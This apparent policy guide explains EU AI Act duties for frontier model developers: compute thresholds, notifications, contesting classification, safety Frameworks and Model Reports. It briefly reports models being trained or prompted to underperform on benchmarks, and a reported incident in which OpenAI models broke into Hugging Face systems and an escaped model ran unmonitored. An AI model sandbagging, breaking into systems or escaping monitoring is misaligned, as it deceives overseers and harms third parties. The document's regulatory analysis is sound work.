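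The AI Office could look for undeclared training runs by keeping a map of large computing clusters and their owners, or by investigating models that perform too well for their reported compute. However, such performance could result from a more efficient training method as well as a false declaration. Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and the Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. Whistleblowing may be the most useful check in the near term, since many employees will know roughly how large their company's main training run was. Chips that securely log their own activity could eventually provide better evidence, but they were not yet available in 2025.

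### How good a trigger is compute?

The main argument for using compute is that a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, argues for using it as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The filter also tends to spare small companies, because large amounts of compute are expensive. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million.

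Alternatives to a compute threshold would work less well for triggering notification. A cost threshold would need regular adjustment as computing gets cheaper, and companies would disagree about whether to include salaries and failed experiments. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but a developer can obtain them only after training, and can train or prompt a model to underperform.

Critics object that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. Hooker argued in 2024 that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that the 10^25 threshold has no clear scientific basis. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers by the Canadian AI developer Cohere, accepts that compute is easy to verify and compare but warns of its limitations. In their response to Hooker, Erben and colleagues largely concede that compute is a poor measure of capability. They report that the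 link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and rely on the Commission's power to designate smaller models.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use that power to designate ESM3, a protein-generating model that took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, which is doubtful because it does not generate ordinary language, images or video. Designation also requires the Commission to find the model itself, whereas a developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches the compute threshold.

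As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. But Erben and colleagues also found that compute in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold each year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. They recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This tenfold increase would offset only about a year and a half of that growth.

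The wording of the Act favours raising the compute threshold, because its standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve. But a level of capability can still be dangerous after better models exist, and a higher threshold would leave more models at that level to the Commission's discretion.

A model can often give better answers by computing more during use, either working through a problem at length or making many attempts, but this does not add to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10^24 in one that uses these techniques, though the figures are illustrative and not measured. Erben and colleagues considered such techniques a matter for the businesses that use a model, and so outside a threshold for developers. That is less convincing when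 the developer itself designs the model to reason at length. The threshold still counts some of the compute behind this reasoning, because the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason is part of training.

Estimates of how many models are above 10^25 FLOP vary widely. Erben and colleagues used data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large models, to project the cumulative number at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across the three dates, their ranges ran from a low of 25 models to a high of 2,007. Bertuzzi (April 2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. Even tens of models could strain the AI Office if it wanted to examine each one closely.

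The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without rewriting the law. France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code's safety chapter, also support a revision. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposed Omnibus missed an opportunity to raise the "outdated" threshold, according to Kroet. The final Omnibus did not change it, and as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the developer in the main example could train its model at 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP without notifying anyone.

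## Filing the notification and contesting the classification

A sufficient notification can fit on one page. For a model that will pass 10^25 FLOP, the Commission mainly wants the compute estimate and an explanation of how the provider reached it. A provider that wants to argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk needs much more evidence, and must submit it with the notification.

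### Who files, and where

In 2025, a European Commission web page directed providers to an AI Office mailbox and offered practical guidance on the notification. The page now directs them instead to EU SEND, which they "must use", and links to technical guidance on submitting documents there.

The European Commission's summary page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, still lists the mailbox as the place for providers to send notifications. A developer that finds this page first could easily send its notice to the wrong place. It should file through EU SEND and use the mailbox only for questions, if at all.

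Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines specify who must sign the notification. The European Commission accepts documents from the provider or, where applicable, its authorised representative in the EU. A non-EU provider must appoint a representative before release but not before training, so an American developer that notifies before training may have to file the notification itself. A sensible signatory can explain the estimate and knows when the company approved the training plan.

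### What the notice must contain

Article 52(1) requires enough information to demonstrate that the model meets the condition for notification. The European Commission interprets this as covering two things in particular:

- the estimated compute that triggered the notification, in FLOP and to two significant figures;
- the method behind the estimate, including any approximations the provider made where it lacked precise information.

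A company that notifies because it has heavily modified someone else's model should report the compute used for the modification, since that triggered its duty to notify.

The Commission's list does not include a release date, a description of the model's abilities or a safety plan. So the AI Office learns that a large model is coming, but not necessarily what it will do or when it will be released.

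A provider with uncertain figures should file its best estimate on time and explain the uncertainty. Including a range with the estimate helps, because two significant figures suggest more precision than the Commission's 30 per cent tolerance requires.

The guidelines have no procedure for correcting the estimate after training. If the run ends at 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead, the model's classification stays the same and the new figure belongs in the technical documentation, which the provider must keep up to date. A short follow-up through EU SEND would still be worthwhile, because the AI Office may later compare the notification with the technical documentation and ask why the figures differ.

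### A model notice

The developer in the main example approved its training plan on 1 March 2027 and has until 15 March to notify the AI Office. It files this notice on 8 March.

| Entry | The developer's text | What would draw questions |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Company name, address and a contact on the training team | A contact who cannot explain the estimate |
| Trigger | Training compute will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Plan approved 1 March 2027; training starts 5 April | No approval date, or one more than two weeks before filing |
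| Estimate | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | "More than 10^25 FLOP", with no figure |
| Method | 16,000 H100 chips × 60 days × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second (16-bit peak) × 40 per cent utilisation | A total without its inputs, or a peak speed without the precision |
| Approximations | Utilisation based on an earlier run on the same cluster. At 20 per cent, the total would be 1.6 × 10^25; at 60 per cent, 4.9 × 10^25 | A utilisation figure with no basis |
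| Cross-check | 6 × 300 billion parameters × 18 trillion tokens ≈ 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | A large, unexplained gap between the two methods |
| Scope | Covers pre-training and fine-tuning. No reinforcement learning or private synthetic data planned | No mention of later training or synthetic data |
| Classification | The developer does not contest it | A claim that the model is safe, with no evidence |

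The estimate, method and approximations are enough to satisfy the guidelines. The developer adds the cross-check and the scope because an official would probably ask about them next. The approval date shows that the notice is on time.

An official might question the entry on scope even as written. Reinforcement learning is a common part of training, so the official might doubt that a developer building a model of this size has no plans for it. The estimate should include the compute for any reinforcement learning the developer already plans to do. If the developer makes those plans later, the notice at least records what it had decided by 8 March.

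### Arguing that the model poses no systemic risk

Article 52(2) allows a provider to argue that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk even though it meets the condition. The provider must submit these arguments with its notification, so it has the same two weeks to prepare them. A provider that notifies before training must make these arguments before the model exists.

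The European Commission accepts that a provider may try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning that it will not match the most advanced models. The provider should include the benchmark results it has or, for an unfinished model, forecasts based on methods such as scaling analysis, which extrapolates from the results of smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to submit anything else that bears on the model's capabilities. Its examples include:

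- the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples;
- how the provider selected and processed the data, and how it trains the model;
- the types of input and output, the tools the model will use and the length of text it can handle.

A provider may instead accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but deny that it poses systemic risks. The Commission gives no example of an argument that would succeed, and it rejects the most obvious one, that the provider's safeguards make the model safe. In its view, such a model still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and reducing. This seems right, because otherwise a company could escape the duty to maintain safeguards by promising to have them.

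The distinction between a safeguard and a characteristic of the model is not always clear. A developer that removes virology papers from its training data might call this data selection, which the Commission wants information about, or a safeguard, which it will not accept as grounds for an exemption. The label probably makes little difference, because the Act compares models by their overall capabilities, and a model that is weak in virology could still match the most advanced models in most other respects.

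The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission will assess whether the provider's arguments are substantiated well enough to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Article 52 does not use that word and refers only to "sufficiently substantiated arguments", so a provider could claim that the Commission requires more than the law does.

The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far its training compute exceeds the threshold. A developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have an easier case than the developer in the example, at 3.3 × 10^25. To contest the classification, that second developer could train several small models on the same data, extrapolate their scores to the full size, and show that the predicted scores fall well below those of the leading models on many benchmarks. A single poor result would not be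 enough, since a model can be weak at one task and strong at most others.

Providers should find it easier to argue for an exemption as the best models improve and the threshold stays the same. If tens of models pass 10^25 FLOP, as Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, they cannot all be among the most advanced, and providers of the weaker ones could argue that their models do not meet the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. The Commission could reply that the Act allows rebuttals only "exceptionally", which rules out exempting most models. Raising the threshold, which the Commission describes as under review, would avoid much of this dispute.

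### While the Commission decides

Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the second-tier duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. A provider that stopped its safety work while it waited would therefore be in breach for that period, whatever the Commission decided.

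Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file, subject to confidentiality. It must also give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for that decision.

A developer that notifies early may get an answer before the duties begin. The European Commission says that if it rejects a provider's arguments, the provider's duties run from the moment the model meets the compute threshold. In the example, that happens on 23 April, 46 days after the developer files its notice. If the Commission accepted the arguments within those 46 days, the second-tier duties would apparently never start. If the Commission took longer, the developer would have to comply from 23 April until the Commission accepted its arguments.

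A provider with an exemption must notify the Commission again if it learns that the facts behind the decision have changed or will change substantially, or that the information it gave was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. For example, a developer that obtained an exemption by forecasting mediocre scores would have to notify the Commission again if the finished model turned out to be among the best. Even if nothing changes, the Commission can still move an exempt model into the top tier by designating it.

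### Designation without a notice

The Commission can designate a model for two different reasons, and the reason determines when the provider's duties start.

The first is that the provider should have notified and did not. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the provider gains no time by staying silent. The Commission can also fine it. If the developer in the example never notified and the Commission designated its model in September 2027, the developer would have been subject to the second-tier duties since 23 April. The Commission does not have to find that the provider hid anything. Recital 113, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 113* (2024), also covers models that nobody had previously known to meet the requirements.

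The second reason is that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even though it does not meet the ordinary condition. Here the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The Commission must base that decision on Annex XIII of the Act, which lists:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
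- the compute used for training;
- the types of input and output;
- performance on benchmarks and other evaluations of capabilities;
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model;
- the number of registered end users.

The capabilities criterion includes how autonomously the model can act and which tools it can access. The European Commission says either factor "can be decisive", which matters for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking their own actions. A model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train could enter the top tier because it operates software unusually well, or because a very large number of businesses depend on it.

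The Commission can update the criteria by delegated act, but it does not seem likely to do so soon. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by MLex, in which the Commission prioritised reviewing the compute threshold and put off work on the systemic-risk criteria.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

A designation can also start with a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier.

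A simple majority of the panel's members must approve an alert, according to SpringLex's copy of the procedural rules, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With all 60 seats filled, that means 31 votes. The panel must give reasons and sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure interface. The Commission may then use its investigative powers after informing the AI Board, but it does not have to investigate or designate the model.

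*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before it gained enforcement powers. It is doubtful how much they contributed, since the Brussels Times article *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, which covers a Commission statement from just before that year ended, mentions the panel's first meeting but no alert.

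### Asking for reassessment

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask it to reconsider, starting six months after the designation. The provider files the request through EU SEND and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. A benchmark result that the provider already had but did not submit would not qualify. A fall in the number of users might, as might evidence that newer models were much more capable.

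The Commission must take the request into account, but it "may decide" whether to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait six months from that decision before applying again. For example, a provider designated on 1 February 2027 could first apply on 1 August. If the Commission reassessed the model and confirmed the designation on 1 November, the provider could apply again on 1 May 2028.

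Article 52(5) offers this procedure only for designations under Annex XIII. It does not mention models that entered the tier by passing the compute threshold, including those whose providers contested the classification and lost. Providers of these models have no equivalent right to request a review when more advanced models appear, which is a good reason to make a serious case in the original notice.

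### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. It does not set a date for the first list or specify whether the list should include models still in training, whose names and existence a developer might reasonably want to keep secret.

As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a list or announced any designation, and there is no public record of a successful rebuttal. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office says it received information from providers during the first year and held technical discussions with them, but it does not say how many models they notified.

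It is fairly clear that no list has been published, because anyone could read it if it had been. The lack of known rebuttals is weaker evidence that no provider has contested its classification, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on providers' arguments, and it may have accepted or rejected some in private. Until the list appears, a business choosing a model to build on cannot check an official register to see whether the model is in the top tier. It has to ask the provider or rely on outside estimates of the model's training compute.

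## Submitting the safety and security Framework

After the notification, a signatory of the Code must give the AI Office its Framework, which contains the company's rules for developing, releasing, using and securing its models. The AI Office does not approve in advance either these rules or the decisions a company makes under them. Officials can ask questions or use their enforcement powers, but the Code does not require the company to wait for a reply before going ahead.

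An official might learn from a Framework that a company will not release a model able to help novices make a known pathogen until its filters pass certain tests. The official would need the Model Report to learn whether the company's next model has that ability.

### What the Framework must contain

Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory must describe in general terms everything it does or plans to do to assess and reduce systemic risk, and must cover several specific items.

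The Framework includes the trigger points for "lighter-touch" evaluations. These tests, often automated, take fewer resources than full assessments, and the developer runs them between full assessments to check whether a model is changing faster than expected. The developer can set the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the tools available to the model, and must justify its choice. The developer in the main example might test its model after every 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would mean six rounds of tests during the 60-day run, about nine days apart.

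The company must also define risk tiers, which are levels of danger based on what a model can do, and explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It outlines the safeguards it would need once a model reached each tier.

For every risk that has tiers, the company also estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. It may draw on surveys or on forecasts produced with other companies, but must state its assumptions and uncertainties. The Code treats information about future developments as subject to change, so a company should not be in breach merely because its forecast turns out to be wrong.

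A signatory must disclose whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed, and by what process. For instance, if a company would delay a release at the request of a national security agency, its Framework should describe that arrangement. The results of independent evaluations do not count as outside influence here, because the Code covers them separately.

The remaining items cover who is responsible for managing systemic risk, how the company updates the Framework, and how it determines that an update is confirmed.

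### From a risk tier to a decision

Measure 4.1 requires a company to define its risk tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, though it may add other metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached, so that the company has planned for a riskier model than its current one.

A company must use tiers for the four risks that the Code specifies in an appendix: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

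Suppose the developer in the main example tests for cyber offence on 20 simulated company networks. It places a model in Tier 2 if the model breaks into at least 4 of them without help, and in Tier 3 if it breaks into at least 12. At Tier 2, only vetted customers may use the model for security work. At Tier 3, the developer will not release the model until the model is better protected against theft.

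The finished model breaks into three networks, which puts it in Tier 1. But the developer must also apply a safety margin. Under the Code, the margin must account for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may improve after the assessment, the testers may not have drawn out its full ability, and attackers may get around the safeguards. The developer has therefore chosen to apply each tier's safeguards from half of that tier's score. Tier 2 starts at four networks, so its safeguards apply from two, and the developer treats the model as Tier 2 and restricts access.

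In addition to identifying the tier, the developer must explain why vetting customers makes a Tier 2 risk acceptable, and must judge the model's overall risk as well as each risk separately. If it cannot show that the risks are acceptable, or can foresee that they soon will not be, Measure 4.2 requires it to fix the problem before going any further. This applies during development too, so a company that finds an unacceptable risk halfway through training may not finish the run and deal with the risk before release.

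The company applies its own criteria, so the main external check is the requirement to give the AI Office those criteria and the reasons for them. This makes it harder for the company to invent a more convenient standard when a release is at stake.

### The Security Goal

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its security must resist. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, such as criminal groups. Under Measure 6.2, the signatory then chooses protections that meet the goal, and may phase them in as the model becomes more capable. A model is exempt if the weights of a more capable one have already been published, since a thief could download those instead.

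A company could easily leave the Security Goal out of its Framework, because the numbered items in Measure 1.1 do not mention it and the Code expressly requires it only in the Model Report. The general description of security measures should still cover it. A company would be wise to name the attackers there, because a list of protections means little unless the reader knows whom they are meant to stop.

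OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) only partly identifies the attackers its security measures are meant to stop. It lists staff screening and restricted network access for running models under "Insider threats", but it does not name the outside attackers that its other protections, such as encryption and approval by several people for access to weights, should stop. Anthropic was more specific in May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company reasoned that the weapons threat it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. An official may disagree with this reasoning but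 can see which attackers the company has decided not to defend against.

### Deadlines

A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must then give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days.

The developer in the main example notified the AI Office on 8 March 2027, so it must confirm the Framework by 5 April, the day training starts, and provide access to it by 12 April. If it had waited until the notification deadline of 15 March, these dates would be 12 April and 19 April. Either way, the AI Office might not see the Framework until the model has been in training for a week or two.

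The two-week limit before release matters when a model passes the threshold late in its development. A company that notifies three weeks before release has only one week to confirm its Framework. If it then takes the full five business days to provide access, officials will have about a week to read the Framework before release.

A company that already has a confirmed Framework when it starts work on a new model appears to meet both deadlines automatically, if the Framework still fits that model. The AI Office would then receive a notification for the new model but no new Framework.

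The rules are looser for updates to the Framework. The Code sets no fixed deadline for confirming them and requires only that they follow an assessment of the Framework "without undue delay".

The company must carry out such an assessment at least every 12 months, counting from the release of the model. If the developer in the example releases its model on 1 September 2027, the first assessment is due by 1 September 2028. The company must assess the Framework sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined, for instance after a serious incident or a sudden increase in a model's abilities.

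The assessment has two parts. The company considers whether its processes suit its models, including those it expects to build or release over the next 12 months. It also records where and why it broke its own rules and, if a breach might happen again, plans how to put it right. The web page for Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026) has an example from before the Code. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that the risk was minimal, but it then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. An official reading this report would want to know whether the company had fixed the problem or relaxed the rule.

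### Two published frameworks compared with the Code

OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of its Framework under the Code. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary, and the company says it will use separate documents where regulation requires something more or different. The table covers only published text. Either company may have given the AI Office unpublished details, so a gap in the table does not prove a breach.

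| Item in Measure 1.1 | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger points | Release of an updated model, or reason to believe that a model's risk has changed; tests "may" take place "from time to time" | None for lighter tests; a Risk Report every three to six months, and extra analysis of some more capable models |
| Risk tiers | Three each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control; none for harmful manipulation | Four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems, one for automated research; none for cyber offence or manipulation |
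| Acceptance criteria | Remaining risk must be within "acceptable levels", allowing for a safety margin; the company makes a "holistic judgment" | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Safeguards for each tier | A general description, with no link to tiers | Set out for each threshold |
| Forecasts of the next tier | None | None |
| Outside influence | Experts may advise on a proposed release; government feedback may inform risk assessments | Outside reviewers comment on some Risk Reports; competitors' conduct can affect whether the company delays a model |
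| Responsibility | The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees risk for EU purposes | The Responsible Scaling Officer implements the policy |
| Updates | The legal team oversees them; changelog within 30 days for material changes | The board approves them; changelog by the effective date |

The clearest departure from the Code is OpenAI's omission of tiers for manipulation, which the Code requires. The company argues that monitoring how people use a model is a better way to deal with influence operations than testing it before release. This argument has some merit, since the harm depends on the campaign as much as on the model. But the Code offers no such alternative for this risk, and at least one competitor, Google DeepMind, introduced an exploratory threshold for manipulation in its September 2025 framework, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on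 AI risk (*Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, 2025).

Anthropic does better on safeguards because it links them to thresholds, but it gives two sets: its own plan and its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop novel biological weapons, it recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses. An official needs to know which set the company will treat as its condition for proceeding.

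### Unmeasurable tiers, missing forecasts and loose safeguards

The table shows how three defects that make a Framework hard to check might appear in its cyber section. For each, it also gives a stronger version of the text for the developer in the main example.

| Weak entry | Problem | Stronger entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 2: the model gives attackers substantial help | Two testers could disagree about what is "substantial" | Tier 2: the model breaks into at least 4 of 20 test networks without help |
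| We track progress towards Tier 3 | Gives no date and no reasoning | We expect a Tier 3 model between early 2028 and mid-2029, if our training compute doubles each year |
| We apply safeguards appropriate to the risk | Commits the company to nothing in particular at any tier | At Tier 2, only vetted customers may use the model for security work, and we log every session |

OpenAI's published tiers do not state which test results would place a model in each tier. A model is in Tier 2 for cyber offence if it provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks, and the examples do not include a test or a score. OpenAI says it sets performance levels for its tests in advance, but the document does not give them. The Future of Life Institute found the same weakness in an earlier OpenAI policy, whose thresholds were mostly qualitative and had no clear link to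 particular tests.

The Code lets a company change a test whenever it needs to, as long as it updates the Framework and explains why. This flexibility addresses a reasonable argument for keeping tiers general. Anthropic explained in 2024 that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or raise alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests change often. It still says it cannot specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Updating the Framework takes some paperwork, but it lets officials tell when the standard has changed.

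The missing forecasts are harder to excuse. The Code accepts wide ranges, and companies have had a template to copy since August 2025, when METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework with a section on "estimated timelines to higher tiers". In a later edition, METR marked which parts come from Measure 1.1. A company might well leave such dates out of a public summary for commercial reasons, but the AI Office should expect to find them in the full version.

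### How the frameworks score

There is no published scorecard for the final Code. The closest is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI. It assesses the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and it gives supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

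Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
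| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The last row is the most relevant to Measure 4.1 because it covers how companies decide what level of risk to accept. Copying would help least there, since every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Companies therefore have few good examples to follow when they define the measurable tiers the Code calls for.

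These scores do not measure compliance with the Code. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the probability and severity of the harm they will tolerate, whereas the Code accepts qualitative estimates such as "moderate", so a company could satisfy the Code and still score badly. Companies also earn credit for making a commitment, and the study does not assess its quality or whether they keep it. The study predates both documents compared above, so Anthropic's 34 per cent is for a policy the company has since rewritten.

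The 2025 study *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matches passages from more than a dozen companies' documents to individual measures in the Code's third draft. It gives no scores and expressly does not judge legal compliance.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe.

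In the current version, Anthropic promises a delay only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have catastrophic risk under control. In the second case, it will delay until it matches them. Both promises apply only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic has since clarified that it may also pause in other circumstances, but it does not promise to.

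*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

The change is in tension with the Code, which Anthropic has signed. Measure 4.2 makes no exception for companies with careless competitors. Under its own policy, Anthropic could decide that the risk from the industry as a whole is high, argue that its model adds relatively little to it, and go ahead if its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, approve. Anthropic might reply that a small addition to an existing risk is acceptable. Signatories write their own criteria, so it could make this argument, but it would have to justify it in the Framework it gives the AI Office. Stelling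 and colleagues warn that if companies measure risk against each other, standards can fall across the industry without anyone breaking a rule.

### OpenAI's revisions after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, they included an unreleased model, and all had a reduced tendency to refuse cyber tasks. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that another model, Astra, might also meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.

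OpenAI announced the same day that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company admitted the escaped model had been running without monitoring. OpenAI made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20 per cent more compute. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

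OpenAI wrote a separate Framework for the Code, so rewriting its Preparedness Framework does not automatically change the document the AI Office has. But the events of that summer closely match the Code's examples of grounds for a new assessment, which include serious incidents and materially changed capabilities. OpenAI also has to keep the Framework it wrote for the Code up to date, so that document should reflect any change in how it monitors training.

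### What a changed Framework must explain

Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog. A good changelog entry about OpenAI's monitoring would describe the old practice, the new one and the failure that led to the change, rather than just "we strengthened oversight of training".

Anthropic's public changelog explains some changes in more detail than others. The July 2026 entry lists five changes, mostly with reasons, including why the company now shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. The February 2026 entry, from when the company dropped the promise to pause, has only two sentences, which describe the new version as "a comprehensive rewrite" and link to a separate post for the reasoning. In a Framework under the Code, the company would need to put that explanation in the changelog and show why its new criteria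 still keep risk acceptable.

The AI Office should look most closely at changes that make it easier for a company to proceed, such as a higher threshold, a narrower list of attackers or a safeguard that has become optional. The Code does not forbid these changes, and some will be sensible corrections. But Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was a reasonable adjustment or a weaker commitment to safety.

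A company may also have to add to its Framework when a model reaches the highest tier it defines. OpenAI's published tiers for cyber offence stop at Tier 3, for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Measure 4.1 requires a tier that the company's models have not yet reached. If Astra or a later model reaches Tier 3, OpenAI would have to define a fourth tier, outline the safeguards for it and estimate when its models will reach it.

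## Preparing the Model Report before release

Only signatories of the Code have promised to write a Model Report, but the AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to do much of the work needed to produce one.

### What the Act requires of every provider

Article 55(1) contains the second-tier duties on evaluation, risk reduction, serious incidents and security. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous.

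Article 53 adds the technical documentation. Annex XI of the Act sets out its minimum contents.

| Provider | What the documentation must cover |
|---|---|
| Every provider of a general-purpose model | Intended tasks and the systems the model can go into; acceptable-use policy; release date and distribution; architecture and number of parameters; types of input and output; licence; training methods and main design choices; origin and selection of the data; compute, training time and energy consumption |
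| Providers of models with systemic risk, in addition | Evaluation methods, criteria and results; adversarial testing and changes such as fine-tuning; where relevant, how the software components of the system fit together |

A provider must keep this documentation up to date but has to hand it over only on request. A developer that has not signed the Code therefore has no deadline for showing officials its test results, although it still has to persuade the Commission that it complies. A signatory promises to send its results without being asked.

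Under Measure 10.1, Signatories also keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least 10 years after release, but do not send them. The Model Report needs only a high-level description of the architecture, so officials who want more detail have to ask for it.

### What goes into the report

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Code, which set out the Model Report's contents. The last column shows what the developer in the main example might include.

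| Measure | Contents | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Description | Architecture, abilities, training, uses, versions and intended behaviour | A 300-billion-parameter language model, with a public version and one for vetted security customers |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, what would change that, and how the company decided | The paragraph drafted below |
| 7.3 Assessment and safeguards | Risk scenarios, evaluation results, samples, safeguards, security and plans for six months | Results on 20 test networks, customer vetting, and a new plan for reinforcement learning |
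| 7.4 External reports | Reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers; why the company chose its evaluators, or why it had none | An outside team's report on cyber offence |
| 7.5 Wider changes | Anything about the model that materially changes the risk landscape | A training method that other developers could copy |

The description must include the company's rules for the model's behaviour. These cover the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything). The company must also disclose whether it uses the model to develop, supervise or test other models. An official could learn from this that a new model's main safety monitor is an older model from the same company.

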